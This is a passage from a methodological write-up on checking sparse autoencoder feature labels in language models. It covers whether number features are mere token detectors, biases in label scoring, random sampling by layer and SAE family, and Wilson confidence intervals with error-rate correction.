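Features from two ordinary kinds of SAE detected under 5% of the backtracking passages without typical words. A feature from a new kind of SAE, trained on the average activation over a stretch of text, detected 66%. The test's design favors the new SAE, because Wang and colleagues removed the words that activated the ordinary SAEs' features and kept those words in the passages without reasoning. The results also depended on how they measured activation. Averaging one ordinary SAE's features over 128 tokens lowered its detection rate on the original backtracking passages by 31 percentage points but raised its rate of correctly rejecting the misleading passages by 24 points.

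Ma and colleagues ran a further test on 248 of the features that had not responded to inserted tokens. They gave a language model up to ten rounds to find text that activated each feature but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate it. None of the 248 counted as a genuine reasoning feature. This method is good at finding flaws, but it cannot show how often a label is wrong, because a feature whose label is right 95% of the time could still fail. A fixed set of texts gives a better estimate of the error rate.

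Results also depend on whether the writer of the test texts works from the feature's label. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), text based on the label "third-person singular verbs" failed to activate its feature, which responded instead to the word "Hates" in film titles. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) had a language model write ten new texts for each feature from examples that activated it. Adding the feature's label to the instructions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. For the meaning-only group, though, the writer has to follow the label, because that group tests the label.

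### Why ordinary label scores can't replace the test

Neuronpedia stores results from a test in which a language model is given a feature's label and some passages with certain tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that the number of marks predicts the answer. In tests of 500 GPT-2 features, passages where the feature was inactive had 3.6 marks on average, and the others had 1.9. A rule given the number of marks in the inactive passages, but not the label, reached 96.9% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the language models.

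Chen recommends reporting every label score next to the best score a rule could get without the label. The four groups also need to use the same sentence patterns as far as possible. If all the year texts came from news reports and all the others from price lists, a feature for news would appear to recognize years.

### Drawing the sample

To estimate how many number features are token detectors, researchers could proceed as follows:

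1. List every feature whose label mentions numbers, quantities, years or dates.
2. Separate labels that claim a meaning ("recent years") from those that describe the text itself ("numbers that end in '33'"). Karne used a language model for a similar step. A token detector with the second kind of label isn't misread, so the study should report the share of token detectors and the share of misleading labels separately.
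3. Divide the list by layer, SAE family and tokenizer, and draw features at random from each part.
4. Find the token or short sequence that most strongly activates each feature, using passages that won't appear in the test. In Gemma 2, this could be the sequence 2, 0, 2.
5. Write the four groups of text, print their tokens, and apply the rule.

Random sampling matters because researchers tend to study striking features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested 100 random features from each SAE and, as a separate group, the 100 that did the most damage when removed. It also tested labels on "harder negatives", passages where the feature is inactive but a similar one is active. For a year feature, many of these passages would probably contain other numbers.

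A fixed rule is also necessary because researchers classify similar features differently. For example, *ScopeSAE* (2026) lists a feature for the day of the month in a date under "token-level / syntactic / noise", while *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) associates nearly the same feature with high-level features that recognize structured data.

Some features may not respond even to the texts that have both the token and the meaning, and the study should count these as unclassified rather than drop them. Wang and colleagues did this when they drew 1,000 features at random from each SAE and had a language model judge ten strongly activating passages for each feature. In one ordinary SAE, 172 features (17.2%) represented a concept that no simple rule about the wording could explain. Some of the other 828 had no clear pattern, so they weren't all token detectors.

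### From a sample to a percentage

Suppose the study finds 60 token detectors among 200 features, an estimate of 30%. The Wilson interval, which Wang and colleagues also use, gives the range of plausible values for a share *p* in a random sample of *n*:

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The 95% confidence interval (*z* = 1.96) runs from 24% to 37%. Writing more texts for each feature would make the individual verdicts more reliable, but only a larger sample of features would narrow this interval much.

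The interval also assumes that every verdict is correct. If the test catches 90% of token detectors but wrongly flags 10% of other features, the corrected estimate is

(0.30 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 25%

Bloom's first GPT-2 dictionary could help measure the first of these error rates. Its features can respond only to a token and its position, so the test should classify nearly all of the dictionary's number features as token detectors. The second error rate is harder to measure because it requires number features that are known to represent a concept.

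### Why one overall figure would mislead

The same 60 features could come from two very different SAE families:

| | Token detectors | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 55 of 100 | 55% | 45% to 64% |
| Family B | 5 of 100 | 5% | 2% to 11% |
| Together | 60 of 200 | 30% | 24% to 37% |

The 30% figure depends on how many features the researchers drew from each family, and it doesn't describe either family on its own. The overall share is 0.9 × 55% + 0.1 × 5% = 50% if 90% of all the number features belong to family A, and 10% if 90% belong to family B. Anyone using one of these dictionaries needs the figure for the family it belongs to.

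Real families may differ less, but Gemma Scope and Llama Scope still show a twofold gap in single-token features under the second detection method, and even that would make a combined figure misleading. Cho and colleagues compared eight SAE designs on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B and found almost identical rates, from 0.92% to 0.99%. Some of the gap between families may therefore come from the models or layers rather than SAE design.

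The share should also be measured separately for each layer. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features distinguish different meanings of the same word, and found that deeper layers helped. If numbers behave like words, token detectors should be less common in deeper layers.

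Dividing the sample still wouldn't isolate the effect of the tokenizer, because Gemma Scope and Llama Scope cover different models and use different training methods. Researchers could avoid this by training the same kind of SAE on each of the matched TokSuite models. To measure the effect of the SAE family, they could compare several SAEs for one model, as Cho and colleagues did with Gemma 2 2B.
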